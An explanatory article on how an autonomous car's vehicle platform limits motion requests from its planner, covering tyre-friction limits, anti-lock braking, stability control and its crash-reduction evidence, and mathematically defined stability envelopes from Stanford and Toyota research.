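# Safe-state fallback in autonomous driving: how the vehicle platform limits the motion it is asked for

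## The planner, the vehicle platform and the request between them

Safe-state fallback is how a self-driving car gets from a fault to a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable, often by stopping. One way to organise it starts by dividing the car into a planner and a vehicle platform. The planner is the software that perceives the car's surroundings and plans its motion, whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or trained it on data. The vehicle platform is the base vehicle, including the steering, brakes, drive and the controllers that run them. The planner sends motion requests to the platform. Each request can be a trajectory (a path with times attached) or just an acceleration and a steering angle.

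The vehicle platform's makers can define a set of permitted vehicle states and commands, called the safe performance envelope. They can build the platform to reduce or refuse any request outside the envelope and to stop the car when it stops receiving usable requests. This can keep a broken planner from throwing the car into a skid, but not from driving gently into a pedestrian whom the perception software missed, because that request is within the envelope. How much harm the platform can prevent depends first of all on what passes between it and the planner.

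### One request, from sensors to tyres

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry street, with slower traffic ahead. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) send data to the perception software, which estimates the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. The planner selects a behaviour, in this case following the slower traffic, and computes a trajectory that slows the car to 40 km/h.

In Serban, Poll and Visser's *A Standard Driven Software Architecture for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, the trajectory sent to the controllers gives only a desired future state, not how to brake or steer. A longitudinal controller takes the target speed and chooses whether to use the brakes, reduce the throttle, or apply engine braking through the transmission. A lateral controller computes a steering angle from the trajectory and the vehicle's dynamic properties. Actuator interfaces then convert the results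 into hardware commands.

The planner requests a deceleration and leaves the braking torque entirely to the vehicle platform. Suppose the planner requests 2 m/s². Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h then takes about 1.4 seconds and 17 metres. If the car weighs 1,800 kg, the tyres must push back on it with a force of 3,600 newtons (mass times acceleration). With wheels of 0.33 m radius, that requires roughly 1,200 newton-metres of braking torque, which the platform has to divide among the four wheels.

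Information also travels upwards. Klomp, Jonasson and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in vehicle motion control for automated driving on public roads*, describe the chain as pairs of messages: planning sends an acceleration request to motion control, motion control sends a torque request to the brakes, and at each step "status and capability" come back. Their example is a truck following another vehicle on a straight road when it starts to rain. The planner has to pick a following distance, and for that it needs to see the vehicle ahead and also to have a trustworthy figure for how hard its own truck can now brake. The stopping distance is

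d = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) a deceleration of 5 m/s² gives 90 metres, and 3.5 m/s² gives 129. So a planner with a flawless view of the road will still follow too closely if the capability signal, the platform's message about what it can currently do, is too optimistic. A specification by the standards body MPAI has the same two-way shape: an actuation subsystem receives trajectories, splits them into commands for brakes, motors and wheels, and reports the combined response to the part that does the planning.

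### Wires, controllers and the missing driver

All of this depends on drive-by-wire, in which electrical signals, rather than the force of a driver's hands and feet, command the steering, brakes and drive. Ordinary cars already have some of the hardware. Electric power steering has a motor strong enough to help turn the front wheels, and lane-keeping functions use the same motor, though a steering column still connects the wheels to the driver's steering wheel.

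Electronic control units, small embedded computers that each handle one function or a few, send the commands. Guo (2020), in *Software System of Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a vehicle usually has 60 to 100 of them, running as many as six to eight different operating systems and more than 100 million lines of code in total. They exchange messages over shared networks, and more than one may command the same actuator. For example, the ordinary speed controller and an emergency braking function can both send commands to the brakes, so Serban and colleagues want each message to carry a priority flag. Such a priority scheme is a natural place to limit what the planner can get.

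The consequences of a fault depend on whether a person can take over. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (automation everywhere, in all conditions). Klomp and colleagues describe how the requirements for a power-steering motor change across these levels. At level 0, a failed motor must not block the steering, and the driver carries on without assistance. At level 3, the car does all the driving within certain conditions, but a person has to respond when it issues a request to intervene. From level 4, the car must provide the fallback itself, and some vehicles, such as Volvo's Vera truck concept, have no driver on board. Shutting off is a good response to a steering-motor fault when somebody is holding the wheel, but with nobody there it leaves the car unsteered. Current proposals for levels 4 and 5 therefore call for steering,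 braking and propulsion that keep working after at least one fault.

### Behere and Törngren's two layers

Sagar Behere and Martin Törngren, engineers at KTH in Stockholm, describe the division between planner and platform explicitly. *A Functional Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Behere and Törngren, 2015) sets out the main components of a self-driving car and gives reasons for placing each in one part of the system or another. *A Functional Reference Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Behere and Törngren, 2016) arranges them in two layers, a "cognitive driving intelligence", which corresponds to the planner, and the vehicle platform. A book chapter, *Systems engineering and architecting for autonomous driving* (Behere and Törngren, 2016), adds a third layer outside the car for supervision and monitoring.

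They consider two extremes for the lower layer: making the platform as "dumb" as possible, or treating it as an autonomous system with limited intelligence.

In the strict sense, a dumb platform only converts each request into torques and a steering angle. A higher-level system has to judge whether the car can or should make the movement. The second kind of platform makes some decisions itself. It can't decide where to go, because it has no view of the road, but it can decide whether a requested movement suits the car's current speed and condition, and what to do if no request arrives. A self-limiting platform is closer to this second extreme, although its checks can be very simple.

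Behere and Törngren recommend a clean split between driving intelligence and vehicle platform, in which the planner sends requests through a defined interface and does not control individual brakes and motors. This leaves open how much the platform should do, since it could either carry out requests as given or limit them itself. Behere's doctoral thesis, *Reference Architectures for Highly Automated Driving* (2016), counts this "vehicle platform abstraction" among the components that distinguish the architecture from similar ones in the car industry.

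Such a boundary is commercially attractive. *AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019), a paper on a simulation tool for safety engineering, points out that manufacturers seldom build a car from scratch. Reusing known components lowers cost and simplifies verification, and the driving intelligence is then added to a legacy platform, roughly in the role of the human driver. The boundary also appeals to suppliers. Aptiv's marketing page, *The Key to Truly Humanlike Driving*, claims that its learned planner works "regardless of the sensors and motion controllers available".

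However, a forward camera reused from an emergency braking system keeps its original field of view, and Mohan and Törngren warn that engineers have to requalify legacy functions once the human supervisor is partly or wholly gone. The same must hold for the platform's brakes and steering, whose makers could count on a driver to notice when something felt wrong.

Behere and Törngren refined their architecture over five years on prototype vehicles in three categories, with academic and industrial partners. This is decent evidence that people can build cars with the planner separate from the vehicle platform, but it doesn't measure whether the separation makes them safer.

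Serban and colleagues later also raised two objections to the scheme, neither of which concerns the boundary between the layers. They say that it puts acceleration, braking and steering into a single component, although carmakers typically deploy them separately, and that it does not make clear which decisions the "decision and control" block makes.

Guo points out a more relevant difference, in where fault management belongs. Behere and Törngren treat it as a subcomponent of decision and control, though they acknowledge that it runs through all the other components. Serban and colleagues separate safety functions from normal control, partly to reduce cost, since safety systems generally have to meet a stricter development standard and separation means the rest of the software doesn't have to. For a platform that is supposed to keep working after the planner fails, a more basic reason for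 separation is that a fault manager inside the planner may fail with it.

### What "limited intelligence" means

Designers of automated vehicles commonly separate environment perception from self perception, as Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues (2017) do in an architecture that draws on the Stadtpilot automated-driving project in Braunschweig. The platform has only self perception. It measures its speed, the speed of each wheel, its accelerations, its steering angle and its yaw rate (how fast the car turns about a vertical axis), and it detects faults in its own parts. It has no data on lanes, junctions, the destination or other people.

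Grip is a borderline case. In the rain example of Klomp and colleagues, the brakes supply the estimate of road friction, so the platform has some information about the road under the tyres but none about ice fifty metres ahead.

"Limited intelligence" here refers to what the platform can sense, not to its computing power. Serban and colleagues describe a throttle controller that models only the car's velocity and the position of the accelerator pedal, and a safe-distance controller that needs only the gap to the vehicle in front, a reference gap and the car's own speed. The arithmetic is about as simple in both, but measuring the gap requires an outward-facing sensor and software that correctly identifies the vehicle in front. A platform with that input can make obstacle-aware checks, which bring new benefits and new ways to be wrong. The basic self-limiting platform doesn't have that input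 and doesn't make those checks.

### Four kinds of planner fault

From the platform's side, a planner can go wrong in four ways: it can send an impossible request, a possible but violent one, a smooth but wrong one, or no current request at all. The same steering command can belong to different kinds depending on speed. Consider a car with 2.8 metres between its axles and a request to turn the front wheels by 5 degrees. If the tyres follow, the car drives a circle of radius

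R = 2.8 / tan 5° ≈ 32 metres

and its sideways acceleration is v²/R. At 20 km/h this is about 1 m/s², an ordinary bend. At 50 km/h it is 6 m/s², and at 100 km/h it would be 24.

The last figure is an *impossible request*, because tyres on dry asphalt can provide only about 10 m/s² of acceleration. The car will not follow the planner's path and may slide. The platform can detect the problem using only speed, steering angle and an estimate of grip.

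At 50 km/h the request is *possible but violent*. Its sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² is twice what Klomp and colleagues take as the upper end of standard manoeuvring for cars. The platform can detect this just as easily, but deciding how to respond is harder. The planner may have requested the swerve because of a glitch or because a child ran into the road, and the numbers reaching the platform can be identical in both cases. Any limit tight enough to stop the glitch will therefore also weaken some correct emergency manoeuvres.

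The platform cannot detect a *smooth but wrong request*. Suppose the perception software misses a pedestrian and the planner asks for zero acceleration and zero steering. A correctly working planner would send the same values on an empty road. Measuring the car's own motion more precisely doesn't help, because the request is wrong only in relation to the pedestrian, and the platform has no data on the pedestrian.

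The remaining kind is a *missing or outdated request*. The planner's computer may crash, a cable may fail, or an overloaded processor may deliver its results late. At 30 m/s, a trajectory that arrives half a second late starts 15 metres behind the car. Timestamps and a timer detect most such cases, but not a planner that has frozen internally and keeps sending the same command with new timestamps. The platform would treat that command as valid, though it could well be smooth but wrong.

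When the planner's requests stop arriving, the platform must still respond, and every response carries some risk. Klomp and colleagues reproduce example ratings under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, in which engineers grade hazards by severity, exposure and how well a driver could control the outcome. The grades run from QM (ordinary quality management is enough) through A to D, the most demanding. On a highway, failure to accelerate is rated QM, while loss of steering and sudden braking are both rated D. Braking hard at the first late message would therefore replace one serious hazard with another, so choosing a safe state takes more care than defaulting to an immediate stop.

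### Why learned planners strengthen the case for limits

Engineers can read the rules of a hand-written planner and trace a bad request to one of them. A learned controller acquires its behaviour from examples, simulation or interaction, and nobody specifies the full control law, as a textbook from RoboticLab explains. Serban and colleagues expect the shift from deterministic to probabilistic components to change how engineers design the software, since classical verification methods do not scale to the latter. Mohan and Törngren make a similar point about deep neural networks, which testers have to treat as black boxes, and cite estimates that a car would need billions of kilometres of driving before anyone could certify it as safe. Most manufacturers cannot drive that far, so they turn to simulation. Checking a bound on acceleration, by contrast, only requires comparing two numbers, so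 an engineer can show that the bound holds for every input, including inputs that no test of the planner produced. The proof remains valid when the company retrains the planner, but it covers only the bound. A planner that has learned from human driving will plausibly make many of its mistakes at normal speeds and with gentle steering, where a limit on the car's motion has no effect.

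## What physics allows, and how stability control keeps a car within it

If the tyres cannot produce the turn that the planner requests, the car runs wide or spins. A useful guarantee is therefore that the vehicle platform has a good estimate of its physical limits and stays controllable close to them. A guarantee that it "cannot exceed its physical limits" is less useful, because it is true of every car, even one that is spinning. Estimating the limits and keeping control near them takes sensors, a model of the car and fast control of individual brakes. Carmakers have sold such systems to human drivers since the 1990s, so there is a long record of crash data on how well they work.

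### The friction circle

Apart from air resistance and slopes, a car can change its speed or direction only through the four patches of rubber that touch the road. The friction force at those patches is at most μN, where N is the force pressing the tyres onto the road and μ is the friction coefficient, which depends on the tyre and the surface. On a flat road N equals the car's weight, mg, which gives

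ma ≤ μmg, and so a ≤ μg

The mass cancels, so to a first approximation a full car and an empty one have the same limit. Braking and cornering draw on the same friction force. They act at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras

a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

where a_x is the acceleration along the car and a_y the acceleration across it. On a graph of a_x against a_y, the permitted combinations fill a circle of radius μg, which engineers call the friction circle.

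Suppose a planner requests a turn of 30 m radius at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The turn needs v²/R = 400/30 = 13.3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The table compares this with three assumed friction coefficients. The dry value of 0.8 is slightly more conservative than the coefficient of about 1 that corresponds to the 10 m/s² used earlier.

| Surface | Assumed μ | Largest acceleration | Tightest radius at 72 km/h | Highest speed for a 30 m radius |
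|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 7.85 m/s² | 51 m | 55 km/h |
| Slippery wet road | 0.4 | 3.92 m/s² | 102 m | 39 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 0.98 m/s² | 408 m | 20 km/h |

The car cannot make the requested turn on any of the three surfaces. On the dry road, it could still follow the planner's 30 m radius if it slowed to 55 km/h first.

The circle also shows how much braking is available during a turn. If the car corners at 2.94 m/s² (0.3 g, a firm but ordinary bend) on the dry road, it has √(7.85² − 2.94²) = 7.28 m/s² left for braking, only 7% less than on a straight. Cornering at 7 m/s², near the limit, leaves 3.5 m/s², less than half the straight-line figure.

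Using one circle for the whole car is a simplification. Each tyre has its own, which changes size as weight shifts forwards under braking and outwards in a bend, so one tyre can reach its limit well before the car as a whole does. The formula also assumes that only the car's weight presses on the tyres. In *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing*, Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) recorded sideways accelerations of up to 29.5 m/s², about three times gravity, in a driverless race car. The car could reach this because the air flowing over it also pushes it down.

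### Actuators, delay and rollover

The motor or steering often limits a requested motion before grip does. *Model Predictive Control for Integrated Lateral Stability*, a 2023 paper on stabilising electric cars, includes limits on motor torque and steering angle as well as on tyre force. Suppose a motor delivers at most 100 kW to an 1,800 kg car. At 20 m/s it can accelerate the car at no more than 2.8 m/s² (power divided by mass times speed), far below what dry tyres allow. If the front wheels turn by at most 35 degrees and the axles are 2.8 m apart, the tightest possible radius is 4 m. On dry asphalt, steering angle limits how tightly the car can turn below about 20 km/h, and grip is the limit at higher speeds.

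Actuators also respond late. Pitschi and colleagues give delays of about 30 milliseconds for the steering and 150 for the brakes on the race car. At 20 m/s, the car covers 3 metres before the brakes respond. The delay is a bigger problem in a skid, because a car rotating 20 degrees per second too fast turns an extra 3 degrees in that time.

Planners commonly use simplified models that leave out some of this. In *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model*, Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues (2019) plan with a model that has constant speed and a constant rate of turn, and they point out that the real car can't necessarily follow the resulting trajectories. They simulate how far the car strays from them and have the planner leave that much room around static obstacles. Platform designers can't assume that every planner does this.

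Rollover has its own limit. In a bend, the sideways force at the tyres tends to tip the car about its outer wheels, and its weight holds it down. The inner wheels lift when

a_y > g × t / 2h

where t is the distance between the left and right wheels and h is the height of the centre of gravity. With t = 1.55 m, a car with its centre of gravity at 0.55 m tips at 13.8 m/s², and a tall vehicle with h = 0.75 m tips at 10.1. Both exceed the 7.85 m/s² that the dry tyres can supply, so both vehicles slide before they tip. Most real rollovers need something else to trip the car. In its 2007 rule requiring stability control, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the US road-safety regulator cites an audit in which kerbs, soft soil, guard rails and the like had tripped about 95% of the vehicles in single-vehicle rollovers.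 Keeping the car on the road is therefore the main way to keep it upright.

### What happens past the limit

In ordinary driving, turning the steering wheel twice as far makes the car turn about twice as fast. According to NHTSA, this stops being true on dry pavement above roughly 0.5 g of lateral acceleration, where the car can also respond more slowly. Few drivers have any practice in that range.

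If the front tyres lose grip first, the car *understeers*, turning less than the steering angle implies and running towards the outside of the bend. More steering doesn't help, because the front tyres are already producing all the sideways force they can. If the rear tyres lose grip first, the car *oversteers*. The rear slides outwards, the car rotates faster than its path curves, and it can spin within a second or two. Engineers measure the slide by the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves.

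Hard braking can also lock the wheels. Friction on a locked tyre acts against the direction of sliding, whichever way the wheel points, so a car with locked front wheels continues straight even when steered. Locked rear wheels can no longer keep the rear of the car in line, so the car tends to spin.

### Anti-lock braking

Anti-lock braking works with wheel slip, which compares the speed of the tyre's surface with the speed of the car:

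λ = (v − ωr) / v

Here ω is the wheel's rotation speed and r its radius. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. A tyre needs some slip to produce braking force, but beyond a certain point more slip gives less force. The brake then slows the wheel faster than the road can spin it up again, and the wheel locks.

The controller has to intervene before that happens. The one Pitschi and colleagues built for their race car calculates the slip of each wheel continuously and switches between three states, "hold", "reduce" and "increase". When the slip passes a threshold, the controller stores the current brake pressure, quickly sets the pressure to a fixed fraction of that value, and holds it there. If the slip remains too high, the controller reduces the pressure further, and once the wheel has recovered, it increases the pressure again. The switching also depends on how quickly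 the slip is changing, which partly makes up for the slow brakes. If the slip is low enough, the controller can raise the pressure above the stored value, in case a noisy sensor triggered the intervention by mistake.

This method doesn't require the friction coefficient in advance, because the wheel's behaviour shows when the tyre is near its limit. If a planner requests 9 m/s² of braking on the dry road, the car decelerates at somewhat less than 7.85 m/s², and the planner can still steer it.

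### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) does for rotation what anti-lock braking does for wheel slip. NHTSA describes its operation for a human driver, and it runs through the same loop many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the car's speed, steering angle, sideways acceleration and yaw rate. Software estimates the sideslip angle.
2. A reference model uses the speed and the steering angle to calculate the yaw rate that the driver is asking for.
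3. The controller compares this with the measured yaw rate. If the car is rotating too fast, it is oversteering, and if it is rotating too slowly, it is understeering.
4. The controller brakes a single wheel to turn the car back. In a left-hand bend it brakes the right front wheel against oversteer and the left rear wheel against understeer.
5. It also cuts engine power and, if necessary, applies further brakes to slow the car.

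Near the limit of tyre grip, steering further adds hardly any sideways force, but braking one wheel can still turn the car. The braked tyre pulls back on one side of the car and loses some of its sideways grip, and both effects help to rotate the car in the desired direction.

The reference model is usually a "bicycle model", which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. In a steady turn it gives

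r_ref = vδ / (L + Kv²)

where δ is the angle of the front wheels, L the distance between the axles and K a constant for how strongly the car understeers. Take L = 2.8 m and K = 0.0025 s²/m. At 20 m/s, front wheels turned by 7.3 degrees give a reference of 38 degrees per second, which is exactly the 30 m turn from the earlier example. The formula has no term for grip, so it would give the same answer on ice.

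Designers therefore cap it. In a steady turn the sideways acceleration equals speed times yaw rate, so the friction limit becomes

r_ref ≤ μg / v

At 20 m/s this cap is 22 degrees per second on the dry road and under 3 on ice. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) caps the target yaw rate in this way so that the car can achieve it. *A Fuzzy Control Algorithm for the Electronic Stability Program* (2011) calculates several limits and uses the lowest. So when a driver steers for a 30 m radius at that speed on the dry road, the controller already aims for about 51 m instead. The cap doesn't move the steering wheel, but the controller treats any faster rotation as the beginning of a spin and brakes to counter it. As the car slows, it can turn more tightly.

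The cap on yaw rate is only as accurate as the friction estimate. If the controller assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 on a road where it is 0.4, it allows twice the yaw rate that the tyres can sustain. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) subtracts a safety margin from the cap, and the margin grows when the achievable yaw rate is less certain.

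When the 2011 fuzzy controller cannot correct both the car's rotation and its sideslip, it puts stability before following the path, because a spinning car won't follow the path anyway. This is a sensible rule for a platform that can't detect where the road goes, but the car may leave its lane while remaining stable. NHTSA acknowledges that ESC cannot add grip, and that a car entering a bend much too fast will still drift off the road, though without spinning. ESC also doesn't help when an inattentive or sleepy driver steers off the road.

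### Does it prevent crashes?

*Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014), an evaluation for NHTSA, is the most informative study of fatal crashes. It covers 59 car models and 54 pickup, SUV and van models that switched from having no ESC to having it, and compares up to three model years before and after the switch. Nobody knows how far each group of vehicles had driven, so Kahane needed a control group of crashes that ESC should hardly affect. He used multi-vehicle crashes in which the studied vehicle was stationary or moving very slowly, another vehicle hit it from behind, or its driver was not at fault on a dry road.

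Cars without ESC had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 control-group crashes, while cars with ESC had 98 and 986. The ratio of rollovers to control-group crashes was 0.246 without ESC and 0.099 with it, a reduction of 59.5%. The calculation excluded models that gained rollover airbags at the same time as ESC, because the airbags could have saved some of the same people.

| Fatal crash type | Change with ESC, cars (95% interval for the reduction) | Change with ESC, pickups, SUVs and vans (95% interval for the reduction) |
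|---|---|---|
| Rollover as the first event | −59.5% (48.7 to 68.1) | −74.0% (67.7 to 79.1) |
| Other single-vehicle crashes, without pedestrians or cyclists | −31.3% (22.1 to 39.4) | −45.5% (39.2 to 51.1) |
| Multi-vehicle crashes with the driver at fault | −16.1% (4.3 to 26.1) | −16.1% (7.8 to 23.7) |
| Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −5.9% (not significant) | +10.7% (not significant) |

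As expected from how stability control works, its effect is largest in the types of crash usually caused by loss of control. Kahane found no significant effect on deaths of pedestrians and cyclists, which also fits, since in most of those crashes the driver had not lost control before the impact.

Data on less severe crashes also suggest that ESC helps, but with more uncertainty. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 and largely the same vehicle models as Kahane. After adjusting for vehicle type and speed, she found that ESC reduced the risk of a single-vehicle rollover by 47.7% (95% interval 16.1 to 67.3%). She had to exclude about half of the vehicles because they had no recorded speed.

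The main critics, A. E. af Wåhlberg and L. Dorn of Cranfield University, argue that early buyers of ESC may have been safer drivers to begin with, that drivers may take more risks once they have it, and that the results of such studies depend heavily on the choice of control crashes. In their 2024 paper, *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, they still found large average reductions of about 70% in rollovers and 60% in run-off-road crashes, and a 13% reduction in multi-vehicle crashes. But the results varied between studies by far more than chance would explain. Studies that compared the same models before and after the switch to ESC found effects about 14 percentage points larger than studies that compared all vehicles. In an older meta-analysis, *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on crashes*, Høye estimated that ESC prevents about 40% of loss-of-control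 crashes, but warned that this figure was probably somewhat too high.

National trends pose the more serious challenge to the earlier estimates. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2023) asked whether US deaths between 1991 and 2021 fell as much as these implied when ESC spread through the fleet. They concluded that the effect on rollovers was at most two-thirds of previous estimates, and they detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes.

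National trends are weak evidence because phones, speeds and the mix of vehicles also changed over those thirty years. The pedestrian result also counts against the idea that ESC owners were just more careful, because careful drivers should hit fewer pedestrians too. ESC seems very likely to prevent a substantial share of loss-of-control crashes, perhaps around half of rollovers, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

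### When the driver is a planner

The US legal definition of ESC, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), includes a means to monitor "driver steering inputs". A driverless car may have no driver to monitor, but the controller only needs a request to calculate its reference from. The system of Pitschi and colleagues can use either a steering angle or a requested sideways acceleration. *Integrating Vehicle Slip and Yaw in Overarching Multi-Tiered Automated Vehicle Steering Control* (2022) describes an automated steering controller that itself limits the yaw-rate command before it reaches the wheels.

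Automated controllers also need stability control. Pitschi and colleagues note that most motion controllers assume a stable car and may fail when it starts to slide. In simulation, they reduced the rear tyres' grip by 20% and tested three controllers, raising the requested accelerations step by step. All three could handle higher requests with stability control than without it. At one setting, the car completed the lap with stability control but spun in the first bend without it. Without stability control, the car was fastest at the last setting before it spun, so there was no warning that the limit was close.

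They then drove the real car for about 40 hours without a spin or a crash. This is encouraging, but they had no comparison car without the system, and the track had no traffic. They also say that results depend mainly on the underlying controller, and that stability control can do little for a poor one.

The crash percentages for human drivers do not apply to automated cars, because they depend on how often people misjudge bends and overcorrect in a panic. A planner may make these mistakes much less often, but if it has such a fault, every car running the same software may have it. The lack of benefit for pedestrians probably applies to automated cars as well.

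A planner can also react badly to the intervention. Politecnico di Milano's *A New Stability Paradigm for Road Vehicles* (2024) argues that stability is a property of the car and its driver together, whether the driver is human or artificial. Late steering corrections can make a car oscillate even if it would be stable with the steering held still. In the underlying model, an understeering car and its driver can settle into a sustained oscillation at speeds between 78 and 177 km/h. Removing the steering delay eliminates the oscillation.

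Suppose the planner requests the 30 m turn and the platform holds the car to 51 m. The planner detects that the car is drifting outside its path and requests more steering. The extra steering can't tighten the turn while the front tyres are at their limit, but if the road surface then improves, the wheels are turned much too far and the car swerves inwards. The platform can reduce this risk by reporting through its capability signal that it is limiting the turn, along with its estimate of the available grip. The planner can then choose a wider path or slow the car instead of steering harder.

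## The safe performance envelope: what it contains and how tight it should be

The safe performance envelope has to permit less than the tyres can deliver, because a faulty planner could otherwise swerve the car across two lanes or brake it to a halt on a motorway without skidding. The envelope also has to be consistent, meaning that a car inside it can always stay inside it, and loose enough for the occasional violent manoeuvre that avoids a crash.

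### States, commands and invariance

An envelope consists of a set S of permitted states and, for each state x in S, a set U(x) of permitted commands. The state is a list of quantities the platform measures or estimates, such as speed, acceleration, steering angle, yaw rate and sideslip. The commands are accelerations and steering angles, or their rates of change.

The envelope is *invariant* if from every permitted state some permitted command keeps the car inside. If f(x, u) is the state one control step after the command u, this means

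for every x in S, there is a u in U(x) such that f(x, u) is in S

Without this property, the car can obey every limit and still arrive at a state where it must break one.

A safe envelope must limit the vehicle's state as well as its commands. Suppose the platform caps acceleration at 2 m/s² and checks nothing else. A faulty planner that continuously requests 2 m/s² never exceeds the cap, but after 20 seconds the car has gone from standstill to 40 m/s (144 km/h). The platform therefore also needs a speed limit, say 30 m/s, and the commands it permits must depend on the car's current speed. At 30 m/s, it can permit only zero or negative acceleration.

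If the platform also limits jerk, even this isn't enough. Suppose acceleration can change by at most J = 2.94 m/s³. A car travelling at 29.6 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s² is within all three limits. Reducing the acceleration to zero takes 0.68 seconds, though, and in that time the car gains another 0.68 m/s and reaches 30.3. The states from which it can still stay below 30 m/s are those with

v + a² / 2J ≤ 30 m/s

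where v is the speed and a the (positive) acceleration. At full acceleration, the platform has to start easing off at 29.3 m/s.

Steering and speed interact in a similar way. With the front wheels turned 5 degrees, the car from the earlier example drives a circle of 32 m radius. If the planner holds that angle and accelerates gently from 20 km/h, neither command looks unusual, but the sideways acceleration passes 2.94 m/s² at 35 km/h. A platform that limits sideways acceleration must then stop the car from speeding up or reduce the steering angle.

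Invariance also depends on the limits staying fixed. When a car drives from asphalt onto ice, the set of controllable states shrinks, and a car that was well inside it may suddenly be outside. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) describes software that converts an envelope into limits on the steering command and re-evaluates the envelope at each control step. According to the paper, if the envelope changes continuously, the calculation must include the envelope's rate of change. Including this rate can account for gradual changes, but not for a sudden patch of ice.

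### Stanford's stable handling envelope

One Stanford dissertation, *A phase portrait approach to vehicle stabilization and envelope control*, adapted envelope control from aircraft to cars. It proposed keeping the car within a stability envelope, which is the set of safe combinations of yaw rate (how fast the car rotates) and sideslip (how far it slides).

Brown, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, use a version that Craig Beal and Christian Gerdes had introduced, the "stable handling envelope". Two pairs of parallel lines bound it:

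|r| ≤ μg / v

|β − br / v| ≤ α_peak

Here r is the yaw rate, β the sideslip angle, and b the distance from the car's centre of mass to the rear axle. The upper inequality is the same friction limit on yaw rate that stability control uses. In the lower inequality, the expression between the bars is the slip angle of the rear tyres, and α_peak is the slip angle at which they produce the most sideways force. Keeping the slip angle below α_peak prevents the rear from sliding out.

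The Stanford test car, X1, weighs 2,009 kg and steers by wire. With its parameters, at 10 m/s and a friction coefficient of 0.75, the formulas give a maximum yaw rate of 42 degrees per second and a maximum sideslip of about 10 degrees when the car isn't rotating. According to Brown and colleagues, the resulting envelope is invariant for their model of the car, meaning that from any state inside it, some steering input keeps the car inside.

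Their controller runs 100 times a second. Each time, it plans the front tyres' sideways forces over roughly the next four seconds, aiming to follow the requested path with little change in steering while staying inside the envelope. It converts the first force into a steering angle, then plans again. It also keeps the planned positions clear of obstacles and road edges, which a basic self-limiting platform cannot do because it lacks the data.

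In one test, the path contained a hairpin too tight for the car's speed of 10 m/s. The controller let the car run somewhat wide of the path and, when the yaw rate reached its bound, reduced the steering angle until the car was back within the envelope. The car didn't spin. On a feasible path at 9 m/s, with a peak sideways acceleration of 0.6 g, the car stayed within 0.2 m of the requested line, so the envelope still allowed fairly hard cornering.

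The evidence comes from a few manoeuvres with one car, on a surface whose friction the researchers had estimated beforehand. The controller also imposes a heavy penalty for crossing the envelope rather than forbidding it, because with strict limits the optimisation might have no solution. The software therefore permits exceptions, even though the mathematical property it applies is strict. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization*, which uses the same envelope a decade later, has a similar penalty.

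### Toyota's recoverable envelope

A car can leave the stable handling envelope without spinning, and rally drivers do this deliberately. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the car could leave the envelope briefly and return. *Dual-Envelope Constrained Nonlinear MPC for Distributed Drive Electric Vehicles Drifting* (2026) also finds by calculation that some states beyond the steady-state limit on yaw rate can still lead to a stable drift if the controller keeps acting on the car.

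*Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Karino and colleagues, Toyota Research Institute, 2024) therefore defines a larger set, the Maximal Phase Recoverable Parallelogram. It contains the states from which some control action can still stabilise the car, including states in which the car would spin without correction. The paper's method calculates part of this set while the car is moving, chosen so that the car doesn't spin past a desired sideslip angle.

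A US patent, *System and method for determining a maximum phase recovery envelope* (2026), describes how to construct a closely related set:

1. Choose the largest sideslip angle the car may reach, for example 90 degrees or a more cautious 45.
2. Calculate the yaw rate at which that angle would stop growing under full countersteer, with no throttle and no brakes.
3. Starting from this point, simulate the car's motion forwards and backwards in time to trace the edge of the recoverable states.
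4. Repeat this for the opposite direction and replace the curves with straight lines.

The envelope depends heavily on speed and friction. In the patent's examples, it is smaller at 20 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.5 than at 10 m/s with a coefficient of 0.95. The simple yaw-rate limit μg/v is almost three quarters lower in the faster case.

The Toyota researchers' controller predicts the car's motion with a nonlinear model. It reproduces the driver's inputs unless they would make the car spin or leave the track, in which case it follows the driver's intention as far as it safely can. When the researchers tested it in a full-scale car drifting in steady circles, the car could operate in the unstable region, and the controller intervened only when the car was at risk of spinning or leaving the track.

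A follow-up needs much less computation. Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, fit an ellipse inside the recoverable region, so that a single inequality describes it:

h = d − (aβ² + bβr + cr²) ≥ 0

The constants a, b, c and d set the shape of the ellipse, and h falls to zero at its edge. A control barrier function limits how fast h may fall. In its simplest form, the rule is

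dh/dt ≥ −αh

with a positive constant α, so the car may move quickly towards the edge when it is far away and only slowly when it is near. The steering and drive need time to act, so the researchers use an extended form with the second derivative of h as well. Of all the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter selects the one closest to the driver's. In simulation, this took about 40 millionths of a second per step.

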